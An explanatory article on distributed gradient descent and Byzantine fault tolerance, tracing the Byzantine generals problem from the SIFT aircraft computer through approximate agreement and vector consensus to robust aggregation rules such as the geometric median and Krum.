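# The Byzantine Fault Model in Distributed Gradient Descent and the Failure of Averaging

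## How does distributed gradient descent use an average?

Distributed gradient descent trains a machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine, called a worker, uses its own data to calculate how the model should change and sends the result to a server as a long list of numbers. The server averages the lists, uses the average to adjust the model, and sends the new model back to the workers. Large language models are trained this way in data centres, and the keyboard models on many phones have been too. Errors in the workers' lists can make the average wrong. Computer scientists study this weakness with the Byzantine fault model, which came out of research on fault-tolerant computers around 1980 and assumes that some of the machines may send anything at all.

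### Gradient descent and its stochastic form

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2, a small language model by present standards, has about 124 million. The model's d parameters form the parameter vector x. A loss function assigns a number to the model's prediction on a training example, with higher numbers for worse predictions. Training aims to lower Q(x), the average loss over the whole training set. The gradient of Q at x, written ∇Q(x), is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which Q would rise if the matching parameter rose slightly. To lower Q, gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small positive number γ, the learning rate, from x and repeats the step from the new x.

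A simple model has one parameter, x, and a loss of (x − 3)². At x = 5 the loss is 4, and the gradient, 2(x − 3), is also 4. A learning rate of 0.1 moves x to 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, where the loss is 2.56. A learning rate of 1 would overshoot the minimum at x = 3 and move x to 1, where the loss is 4 again.

The exact gradient takes a lot of computation because Q, and therefore its gradient, averages over every training example. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws a few examples at random, called a mini-batch, and uses the gradient of the loss on those alone for each step. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, trace the method to the statisticians Robbins and Monro and explain its success by the redundancy of training data. If a training set consists of ten copies of a smaller set, its exact gradient takes ten times as much computation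 as the smaller set's but contains no more information. Real data are less repetitive than this, but redundant enough that mini-batch steps are more efficient in practice.

A stochastic gradient is noisy, so any single one may point the wrong way. But if the examples are drawn uniformly at random, it is unbiased, meaning its expected value over all possible draws is ∇Q(x).

### One round with n workers

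A single processor is too slow for large training runs. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of language-model training, roughly estimates that one graphics processor (GPU) training a model of 1.3 billion parameters would handle about 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that rate, a training set of a trillion tokens would take more than three years. To shorten training, many processors compute gradients on different data at the same time.

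Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the standard form of this arrangement. A server holds the parameters, n workers hold or draw the data, and training proceeds in synchronous rounds. In round t:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameter vector xₜ to every worker.
2. Each worker i computes an estimate Vᵢ of the gradient ∇Q(xₜ) on its own examples and sends it back.
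3. The server combines the n vectors into one, F(V₁, …, Vₙ).
4. The server updates the parameters: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ).

The function F is the aggregation rule. In ordinary training it is the average, F = (V₁ + … + Vₙ)/n. Each Vᵢ has d entries, one for each model parameter. Since the rounds are synchronous, the server also needs a way to handle vectors that don't arrive. Blanchard and colleagues have it treat a missing vector as zero. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, let it fill in an arbitrary value.

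In Blanchard and colleagues' version, each worker estimates the gradient from a fresh random sample every round. In Chen and colleagues' version, each worker keeps a fixed share of the data and computes the gradient over that whole share. Averaging suits both methods, for somewhat different reasons.

### Why the server averages

When the shares are fixed and equal in size, the loss on the whole data set is the average of the losses on the shares, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this on a small scale by splitting a batch into four shards, giving each shard its own copy of the model, and comparing the averaged gradients with the gradient of the undivided batch. They agree to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error.

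With random samples, averaging can reduce error without adding bias. If each Vᵢ is unbiased, so is their average, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If the n estimates are also independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance n · σ²/n² = σ²/n, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by a factor of √n.

A small example shows how much averaging helps. Suppose the true gradient for some parameter is 2, and each worker returns either −1 or 5 with equal probability. The expected value is correct, but the variance is 9, and a lone worker would push the parameter in the wrong direction half the time. Now suppose four such workers report independently and the server averages their values.

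| Workers that return 5 | Average | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4/16 |
| 2 | 2 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/16 |

The expected value is still 2, but the variance has dropped to a quarter, from 9 to 2.25, and the step goes the wrong way in only one round out of sixteen on average. With a hundred workers, the typical error would be 0.3.

The effect on training follows from an inequality that Bottou and colleagues prove for a single step. Let L be a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, and let ‖∇Q‖ be the length of the gradient vector. For an average of n independent, unbiased estimates, the inequality becomes:

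expected change in Q ≤ −γ‖∇Q‖² + ½γ²L(‖∇Q‖² + σ²/n)

The first term is the progress that a step makes. The second is the progress lost because the step has finite length and the gradient estimate is noisy. Far from a minimum, the gradient is large, and the first term dominates if γ is small enough. Close to a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but σ² may not, so at a fixed learning rate the noise determines the level at which training stalls. Averaging over n workers divides σ² by n.

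Averaging n estimates takes n times the computation of a single estimate. Bottou and colleagues point out that on one machine, averaging can offer little advantage, because n steps that each use one estimate, with the learning rate divided by n, reach about the same accuracy as one averaged step. But when n machines compute their estimates at the same time, the averaged step takes little longer than a single estimate, apart from the communication. The case for averaging is therefore strongest when there are many workers.

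### Data centres

Inside a data centre, this arrangement is called data parallelism. Every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. In a worked example from *The Life of a Token*, eight GPUs train a model about the size of GPT-2 on 524,288 tokens per update. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens and produces about 256 megabytes of gradients, at two bytes per parameter. The eight GPUs must combine their gradients before any of them can update its copy of the model.

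Machines can combine their gradients without a server. *Parallax* (2018), a system for distributed training, names two widely used designs, the parameter server and the all-reduce. An all-reduce adds up (or averages) a vector across a group of machines and gives each of them the result. Each GPU then applies the same update to its own copy of the model, so the copies stay identical. PyTorch, a common programming framework, averages gradients this way in its data-parallel mode, according to *The Big Send-off* (2025). For a model of one billion parameters at four bytes each, that means an all-reduce over 4 gigabytes in every iteration.

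*ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on compressing this traffic, describes the all-reduce as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. With four machines, each machine cuts its gradient into four pieces. In the reduce-scatter, machine 1 ends up with the sum of everyone's first pieces, machine 2 with the sum of the second pieces, and so on. In the all-gather, each machine sends its summed piece to the others. In effect, each machine is the server for a quarter of the vector, and none needs to hold all four gradients at once.

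Large runs often use the two halves, reduce-scatter and all-gather, separately. *NIXT* (2026), a monitoring tool, recorded a run of Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 2,048 GPUs. Reduce-scatters carried 58.5% of the traffic and all-gathers 41.2%, though these figures include traffic from splitting the model itself. Because 64 GPUs shared each copy of the model, the run averaged 32 gradients, so the number of workers n was 32, not 2,048. Clusters have grown much larger. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that Meta built for its Llama 4 models and that supports synchronous training on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings.

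### Federated learning

In a data centre, one operator owns all the machines and can distribute the data among them at random. Neither is true in federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* to train models on messages and photographs that are too private to collect from people's phones. The data stay on the phone. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the phones, and each phone returns only an update.

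The paper's simplest algorithm, FedSGD, is the four-step round above with a weighted average, in which a phone with twice as many examples gets twice the weight. Its main algorithm, FedAvg, reduces communication by having each phone take several gradient steps on its own data before returning the resulting model. The server then averages the models. If each phone takes only one step, using all its data, the two algorithms are the same, because averaging the points xₜ − γVᵢ gives the same result as subtracting γ times the average of the Vᵢ from xₜ.

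The statistical argument for averaging fits this setting less well. One person's typing is not a random sample of everyone's, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a single phone may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss. A single phone's gradient is therefore no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient on all the data, and two phones that are working correctly may return very different vectors. The arithmetical argument still holds, because if all the phones take part, the weighted average of their gradients is exactly the gradient on all the data.

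Institutions that cannot pool their data use the same scheme with far fewer workers. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes federated training among three US nuclear-weapons laboratories, which exchange model weights through a central server while the raw data stay on site. In a separate project, four US supercomputers jointly adapted a language model to chemistry. Although the organisers gave each site different kinds of chemical task, the combined model still outperformed every model that a site had trained alone, and its test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds.

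Training on phone data has begun to move away from the original design, in which each phone sends a gradient. In Google's older system for Gboard, its Android keyboard, phones computed gradients in cohorts of 6,500. Training one Japanese language model this way took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with contributions from 8.5 million devices. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which Google now uses in production. Phones upload encrypted training examples instead of gradients. Secure hardware on the server side, which Google's own operators cannot look into, then computes the gradients from them.

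### What the average takes for granted

All of these guarantees depend on what the workers send. The shard-by-shard identity holds if each vector is the gradient on its shard, and the variance falls by a factor of n if the vectors are independent, unbiased estimates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) states that plain averaging provably leads to a point where the gradient is zero when all the workers are honest, meaning that they follow their instructions correctly, and their noise has mean zero and bounded variance.

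Nothing in the round enforces that condition. The server receives n lists of numbers and cannot easily tell whether a list came from real data, because checking would mean repeating the work it handed out. McMahan and colleagues noted that a deployed system would have to deal with phones that "send corrupted updates", but left the problem outside the scope of their paper. The problem is serious for an average because a single false vector can move the result anywhere. A worker that may send the server any message at all, through malice or malfunction, is called a Byzantine worker, a standard term that comes from a story about treacherous generals.

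## What was the Byzantine generals problem?

The story of the generals dates from 1982, but the problem behind it arose several years earlier, in the design of an aircraft computer. In 1973, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked the research institute SRI to build an experimental computer that could control an aeroplane's safety-critical functions.

### The SIFT aircraft computer

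*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the design of a computer for aircraft control. NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, which would be safe only while their computers kept working. Teaching material from the University of Pisa gives the target as a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour on a ten-hour flight, equivalent to less than one failure in about 114,000 years. No test could confirm such a rate, so the designers had to prove it mathematically.

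The designers of SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) expected a single processor to fail about once in 10,000 hours, so SIFT ran each critical task on several processors, typically three. Any processor that needed the result read all the copies and took the majority value, so one wrong copy did no harm.

Earlier work on fault tolerance had concentrated on particular ways a component could break, such as a wire stuck at one or zero. Wensley and colleagues abandoned this approach because integrated circuits had become complex enough to fail in very subtle ways. Their design assumed nothing about how a unit fails. They could not calculate how likely different kinds of failure were, so they had to allow for any kind they could not prove sufficiently improbable. This included failures that seemed "unrealistically malicious", although they did not have an attacker in mind.

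Synchronizing the processors' clocks showed how demanding this assumption is. Clocks drift, so the processors had to reset them regularly. In the traditional method, each of three clocks set itself to the median of the three readings. If one clock is faulty, the median is still either a good clock's reading or a value between two good readings. The method relies, however, on everyone getting the same reading from the faulty clock.

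Wensley and colleagues describe how setting each clock to the median reading can fail when a faulty clock shows different times to different clocks. Suppose clock B reads exactly noon and clock A is 20 microseconds ahead. The faulty clock C shows A a time 30 microseconds past noon and shows B a time 10 microseconds before noon. A's readings, in microseconds past noon, are 0, 20 and 30, so it keeps its own time of 20, the median. B's readings are −10, 0 and 20, so it keeps its own time of 0. Neither clock adjusts, and over time they drift apart until the system fails. No algorithm for three clocks can prevent this if one of them may behave arbitrarily, but Wensley and colleagues found one that works for four.

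### How the problem got its name

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) generalized this result in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. They consider n processors, at most m of them faulty, each with a private value such as a clock reading. Normally the processors would exchange values and average them in some way, but if a faulty processor sends different values to different recipients, each recipient calculates a different average. They prove that the working processors can always agree on one list of values, with every working processor's value correct, if and only if n is at least 3m + 1.

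According to the paper, the SIFT team itself had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would be enough. Lamport wrote in a later note on the paper that people generally believed at the time that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. He also credits colleagues who were working on SIFT before he joined SRI with formulating the problem.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the story of the generals. Lamport recalls that the paper's main purpose was to give the problem a new name. He thought that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's puzzle about philosophers seated around a table had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story. Lamport wanted generals of a nationality that would offend no reader. Albania was then a completely closed society, so the first title was *The Albanian Generals Problem*.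 Jack Goldberg, who also worked on SIFT, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, and Lamport switched to Byzantium. One of the paper's proofs still refers to Albanian generals.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, whereas one with a crash fault stops working but never gives a wrong answer. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, counts malicious behaviour and collusion with other faulty components as Byzantine faults.

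The difference affects how many copies of a computation a system needs. If processors can only crash, and the others can detect when they do, m + 1 copies are enough to survive m faults, because at least one processor is still running and any answer it gives is right. With Byzantine faults the system needs 2m + 1 copies, so that the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones. This works only if all the working processors start from the same input, and getting them to agree on it is the harder problem that Pease and colleagues solved. Schneider thinks that most applications can safely assume the milder kind of fault, but that life-critical systems should not, because a design that relies on this assumption may fail when it is wrong.

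Byzantine faults can happen without malice. On 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was loading fuel, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer did too, and eventually all four disagreed with one another. NASA's *Test Stories* traces the trouble to a cracked diode in a unit that supplied the computers with data. The crack shortened some electrical pulses, and the computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so the computers read different messages from the same signal. None of the four computers was faulty. Four computers would have been enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault if the shuttle's software had handled it correctly.

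### Conditions A and B

In the story, several divisions of the Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues look for an algorithm that meets two conditions whatever the traitors do:

- **A.** All loyal generals decide on the same plan.
- **B.** A few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan.

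The authors say condition B is hard to formalise because they would have to define a bad plan, which they do not attempt. Instead, they look at how the generals decide. Each general i sends the others an observation or opinion, v(i), and every general combines the values v(1), …, v(n) into a plan. Condition A holds if all the loyal generals combine the same values in the same way. For condition B, the authors rely on a "robust" method of combining the values. In their example, the generals take a majority vote on whether to attack or retreat. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad.

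That argument is convincing for a choice between two plans, but it is less useful when the values are numbers and a result can be slightly or disastrously wrong.

The rest of the paper is mostly about making sure that the loyal generals have the same values to combine. It is enough to solve this for one general at a time. That general acts as the commander and sends an order to the other n − 1, the lieutenants. The algorithm must then satisfy:

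- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

IC stands for interactive consistency. If each general takes a turn as commander and sends the order "use v(i) as my value", all the loyal generals end up with the same list of values.

The authors first assume that the generals send oral messages, whose contents are entirely up to the sender. They make three assumptions about delivery:

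- **A1.** Every message arrives unaltered.
- **A2.** The recipient knows who sent it.
- **A3.** The recipient can tell when a message is missing.

The first two prevent a traitor from tampering with messages between two other generals or inventing new ones. The third stops a traitor from blocking a decision by staying silent, because the lieutenants treat a missing order as an order to retreat.

### Why three generals cannot handle one traitor

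Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports having been told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is a traitor lying about a loyal commander's order, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack if the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack in both cases.

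By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 receives a direct order to retreat, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore order one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, and both will obey, which violates IC1. Pease and colleagues had already proved that further rounds of messages do not help. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to that proof and warn them to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

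The impossibility extends to larger armies. Suppose that some algorithm let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then run it, each playing the parts of m generals. If one of the three were a traitor, at most m of the 3m parts would be treacherous, so the algorithm would still work. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

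Lamport and colleagues show that three generals with a traitor among them cannot reach even approximate agreement. Suppose the commander sends a time of attack, and the loyal lieutenants only have to settle on times within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the commander's time if the commander is loyal. If three generals could do this, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants could never reach opposite decisions, because their times would be at most ten minutes apart. Since exact agreement is impossible for these generals, approximate agreement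 is too.

### Four generals

With four generals, one traitor is no longer a problem. Lamport and colleagues call their algorithm for this case OM(1), for "oral message" with one traitor:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order the commander sent.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order, one direct and two relayed, and obeys the majority. If there is no majority, the lieutenant retreats.

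In one case, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor and tells the other lieutenants that the order was to retreat. In another, the lieutenants are all loyal, but the commander is a traitor who orders Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat.

| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Order received directly | Orders relayed by the others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
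| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |

In both cases the loyal lieutenants all attack. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages each time and never finds out who the traitor is, but with four generals he no longer needs to know.

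To handle more traitors, the algorithm repeats the relaying step. OM(m) handles m traitors among at least 3m + 1 generals in m + 1 rounds, with each lieutenant acting as commander to pass on what he received in the previous round. The number of messages grows quickly. With seven generals and two traitors, the last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

### What signatures change

The impossibility argument depends on Lieutenant 2 being able to lie about the commander's order. He can't do so if the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, so three generals are then enough to handle one traitor. If the commander signs an attack order to one lieutenant and a retreat order to the other, the lieutenants exchange orders and both see the same pair. Both then know that the commander is a traitor, and they use the same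 fixed rule to choose an order. Lamport and colleagues show that with signatures, the commander's problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors.

But signatures do not stop a traitor from signing a false report of what it has seen. They help with condition A, while condition B depends on how the reports are combined. With a majority vote, more than half of the generals must still be loyal, so tolerating m traitors takes at least 2m + 1 generals. Lamport gives this figure in his note on the 1980 paper, where he also complains that engineers avoid signatures because they think they require too many resources. He points out that protecting against random faults takes much simpler signatures than protecting against an intelligent forger.

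### Agreement on numbers

Lamport and colleagues suggest the median as a natural alternative to the majority vote in the algorithm OM(m) when the values have an order. The median helps, for example, when several processors read a working sensor while its reading is changing, so that each may get a different value. It keeps the value they settle on within the range of the sensor's readings.

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, built a whole method on keeping results within a range. In their version of the problem, each of n processes (running programs that exchange messages) starts with a real number, and at most m of the processes are faulty. The honest ones must finish with numbers that satisfy two conditions:

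- **Agreement.** Any two honest results differ by at most ε, a tolerance chosen in advance.
- **Validity.** Every honest result lies between the smallest and the largest of the honest processes' starting values.

One way to make condition B precise is a validity rule that counts a result as bad if it lies outside the range of what the honest processes reported. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) defines validity more generally, as a rule that assigns a set of acceptable decisions to each possible combination of honest proposals. Under one common rule, if all the honest processes propose the same value, they must choose it. Another requires a decision close to the median of the honest proposals. If a third or more of the processes may be faulty and message delays are unpredictable for an unknown period, an algorithm can satisfy only trivial rules, for which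 some fixed decision is always acceptable.

Dolev and colleagues propose an algorithm that works in rounds. Each process sends its current number to all the others and collects n numbers, filling in an arbitrary value for any that fail to arrive. It discards the m smallest and the m largest, then averages numbers from the remainder to get its value for the next round.

Discarding the extremes keeps the result within the honest range. Suppose a number below every honest value survived. The m numbers the process discarded from the bottom would be at least as low, so at least m + 1 of the numbers it received would lie below the honest range. All of those must have come from faulty processes, but at most m processes are faulty. The same reasoning applies at the top. Every surviving number, including any from a faulty process, therefore lies within the honest range, and so does any average of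 them.

Suppose a system has four processes, one of them faulty. The honest processes P, Q and R hold the values 10, 14 and 20. The faulty process sends 1,000 to P, −1,000 to Q and 14 to R.

| Process | Numbers received | Numbers kept | New value | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 14, 20, 1,000 | 14, 20 | 17 | 261 |
| Q | −1,000, 10, 14, 20 | 10, 14 | 12 | −239 |
| R | 10, 14, 14, 20 | 14, 14 | 14 | 14.5 |

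Plain averaging leaves P and Q 500 apart, both far outside the honest range. Discarding the extremes leaves the honest values between 12 and 17, which halves their spread from 10 to 5. Further rounds bring them as close together as desired.

When m is greater than one, each process averages only the smallest number it kept and every m-th one after it. Each round then divides the spread by at least the number of values averaged. That number is at least two if n is at least 3m + 1, and it is larger when faulty processes are rarer. With ten processes and one fault, the spread falls to an eighth or less in every round. Dolev and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this general form can guarantee faster progress in a single round.

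The requirement of 3m + 1 processes applies to synchronous systems, in which messages arrive within a known time. In an asynchronous system, messages may take arbitrarily long, so a process cannot distinguish a slow process from one that has crashed and can safely wait for only n − m values. Two honest processes may then miss different honest values as well as receive different false ones. The 1986 algorithm therefore needs 5m + 1 processes. *Round and Resilience-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees and Block Graphs* (Fuchs, Ghinea and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers reduced this to 3m + 1. A synchronous system with signatures works as long as fewer than half of its processes are faulty. The same paper lists clock synchronisation, aviation control and distributed machine learning among the uses of approximate agreement.

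Dolev and colleagues note that faulty processes can still make the others run for far longer than necessary by sending enormous numbers in the first round, because each process calculates the number of rounds from the spread of values it first sees. Faulty processes can also shift the result within the range of the honest values. In the example, the three honest values average about 14.7, but if the faulty process sends the same number to everyone, it can make the common result any value from 12 to 17.

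## How did the Byzantine model enter machine learning, and what changed on the way?

Research on approximate agreement in the 1980s dealt with single numbers, whereas a gradient has one number for every model parameter. Between 2013 and 2017, computer scientists extended the Byzantine fault model from numbers to vectors, then to minimising functions, and finally to gradient descent with a server. Statisticians developed similar ideas through work on corrupted data.

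### From numbers to vectors

Dolev and colleagues had required every honest result to lie within the range of the honest starting values. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, replaced the range with the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the honest vectors. For two points, the convex hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle.

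Vaidya and Garg show that applying a method for single numbers to each coordinate of a vector separately can fail. Suppose three honest processes hold the vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a fourth process is faulty. In each coordinate the honest values run from 1/6 to 2/3, so 1/6 is an acceptable result every time. But the combined result, (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), is not a weighted average of the honest vectors, because the entries of any such average add up to 1 and these add up to 1/2. If the honest vectors were probability distributions, the processes would have agreed on a vector that is not a probability distribution.

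Keeping the result inside the hull requires more processes as the vectors gain dimensions. Four processes can agree on a number despite one fault, but they cannot always agree on a vector of three numbers. Suppose their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), the corners of a tetrahedron. Any one of the four processes could be faulty, so the result must lie in the hull of every three of these vectors. Each of those hulls is a face of the tetrahedron, and no point lies on all four faces.

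Vaidya and Garg prove that n processes, up to f of them faulty, can reach exact agreement on vectors of d numbers in a synchronous system if and only if n is at least both 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1. In an asynchronous system, where only approximate agreement is possible, n must be at least (d + 2)f + 1. Mendes and Herlihy independently obtained similar asynchronous results in the same year, and *Byzantine Approximate Agreement on Graphs* (2019) credits Mendes and co-authors with introducing the problem. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so agreeing on a vector of that length while tolerating one faulty process would take more than 124 million processes.

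The algorithms also require a lot of computation. With n processes, f of them faulty, Vaidya and Garg's synchronous algorithm looks for a point in the convex hull of every group of n − f vectors, because at least one such group comes entirely from honest processes. With 50 processes, ten of them faulty, there are about 10 billion groups. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that Mendes and Herlihy's method takes on the order of nᵈ computation, where d is the number of dimensions. They consider that reasonable for robots meeting in two- or three-dimensional space, but not for models with as many as 160 billion parameters.

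Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022), in *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*, later found a protocol that needs only polynomial computation in each round and tolerates any share of faulty processes below a third. The protocol assumes a "validated" setting, where processes can check whether an input is legitimate. A server that receives a gradient has no such check that takes little computation.

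### Combining finished estimates

The other route into machine learning was through robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly corrupted data. In *Distributed Robust Learning* (2015, first released in 2014), Feng, Xu and Mannor wanted to speed up learning from data that contain outliers, some of them possibly malicious. Their method divides the examples evenly among many machines. Each machine runs a robust learning algorithm on its share and sends one finished estimate of the parameters to a machine that combines the estimates.

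Statisticians measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Feng and colleagues note that the average has a breakdown point of zero, because one bad input is enough however many good ones there are. Averaging the machines' estimates would therefore lose the robustness of the algorithm each machine runs. Suppose 100 machines split the examples equally, and each runs an algorithm that withstands up to 40% outliers. Outliers amounting to only 0.4% of all the examples can then ruin the average if they all land on one machine, because they make up 40% of its share.

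Feng and colleagues instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the estimates. The average minimizes the total squared distance, so estimates pull on it harder the further away they are. Every estimate pulls on the geometric median equally hard at any distance, so a minority cannot move it arbitrarily far from a majority that roughly agree. In the example, the method can now withstand any share of outliers up to at least 20% of the data, because ruining half the machines takes more than 40% outliers on each of them.

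Their main theorem also covers machines whose estimates are arbitrarily wrong because of bad data, breakdown or communication errors, which amounts to a Byzantine fault. But their method combines fully trained models once, whereas gradient descent combines gradients in every round. Chen and colleagues object that the method requires each machine to have far more examples than the model has parameters. A phone with a few thousand typed words cannot fit a model with millions of parameters by itself, but it can compute a noisy gradient for that model.

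### Minimising an average cost

*Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) came from distributed computing and studied a general form of the training problem. Each of n agents has its own cost function of a single number x. In machine learning, this would be the loss on the agent's data. The functions are convex, which rules out separate local minima. There is no server, so the agents exchange messages with one another. The goal is for all the honest agents to settle on the x that minimises the average of their costs.

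Su and Vaidya prove that no algorithm can achieve this for all such functions if even one agent may be faulty. For example, suppose three of four agents have the cost x², and the fourth behaves as if its cost were (x − 4)². If the fourth agent is honest, the right answer is x = 1, which minimises the average of all four costs. If it is faulty, the right answer is x = 0. The other agents see the same messages in both cases, so any algorithm must give the wrong answer in at least one.

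Su and Vaidya therefore set a weaker goal, which is to minimise some weighted average of the honest agents' costs, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Ideally the weights would be equal, but they prove that no algorithm can guarantee non-zero weights for more than h − f of the h honest agents. They also give algorithms that reach this limit, with a weight of at least 1/(2(h − f)) for each of those h − f agents. With ten agents, two of them faulty (h = 8, f = 2), at least six of the honest agents each get a weight of 1/12 or more, and the other two may get zero.

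In the simplest of these algorithms, every agent broadcasts its whole cost function. The agents then look for an x where the slopes of the functions, without the f largest positive and the f most negative ones, add up to zero. This applies Dolev and colleagues' method of discarding extremes to gradients. In the example with four agents, it gives x = 0 in both cases, so the algorithm ignores the fourth agent even if it is honest.

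A later report in the series, *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization* (2018), has agents take repeated gradient steps, each sending one message per step, instead of broadcasting whole functions. Su and Vaidya had published an iterative method of this kind in 2016. The report gives large-scale machine learning as the application, where "malicious local data managers" might tamper with the data. If agents can only crash, every honest agent's cost function counts in full and a crashed agent's counts in part. With Byzantine faults, the system loses some of the honest data too.

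That loss matters less when the honest agents' cost functions are similar. If they all have the same minimum, any weighted average of them has that minimum too. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) credits Su and Vaidya with formally proposing the problem of Byzantine fault-tolerant optimisation, and describes later work that avoids the impossibility by making the agents' cost functions overlap. Workers in a data centre that draw examples from the same pool come close to meeting this condition, but phones with different owners do not.

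### The case against replication

In March 2017, Blanchard and colleagues asked how stochastic gradient descent itself could tolerate Byzantine workers. The classical remedy for faulty computers, described in Schneider's 1990 paper, was state machine replication, in which several computers carry out the same commands in the same order. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of applying this to training and rejected both.

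The machines could agree on a sample of data and each compute the update from it, but this would defeat the purpose of distributing the work. Every machine would have to receive the same data and repeat the whole computation.

Alternatively, the machines could agree only on the update. This avoids the repetition, but a Byzantine machine may have proposed the update, and the others cannot tell whether it came from real data. All the honest machines might then apply the same false update. This would satisfy condition A of the Byzantine generals problem, that the loyal generals follow the same plan, but violate condition B, that a few traitors cannot make them adopt a bad plan.

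The objection that replication takes too much computation is weaker if the machines replicate only part of the work, as in a line of research that Liu describes. To outvote f Byzantine workers, a server needs 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. If at most one of thirty workers is Byzantine, three copies are enough, and the thirty workers still do the work of ten. But if up to ten may be Byzantine, each gradient needs 21 copies. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) points out that replication also requires several workers to use the same examples, which is a problem when the data are private.

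### Two proofs in 2017

Blanchard and colleagues instead let each worker compute its own gradient once and changed the aggregation rule. They proved that no fixed weighted sum of the workers' vectors, including the average, can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. Their replacement, Krum, scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and f the number that are Byzantine. The server uses the vector with the lowest score as the update. A vector far from the honest ones can get a low score only if n − f − 2 others are close to it, and the f Byzantine workers are too few to supply them.

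With n workers and d model parameters, Krum takes on the order of n² · d operations. For ten workers and 1,000 parameters, that is about 100,000, compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a method of order nᵈ.

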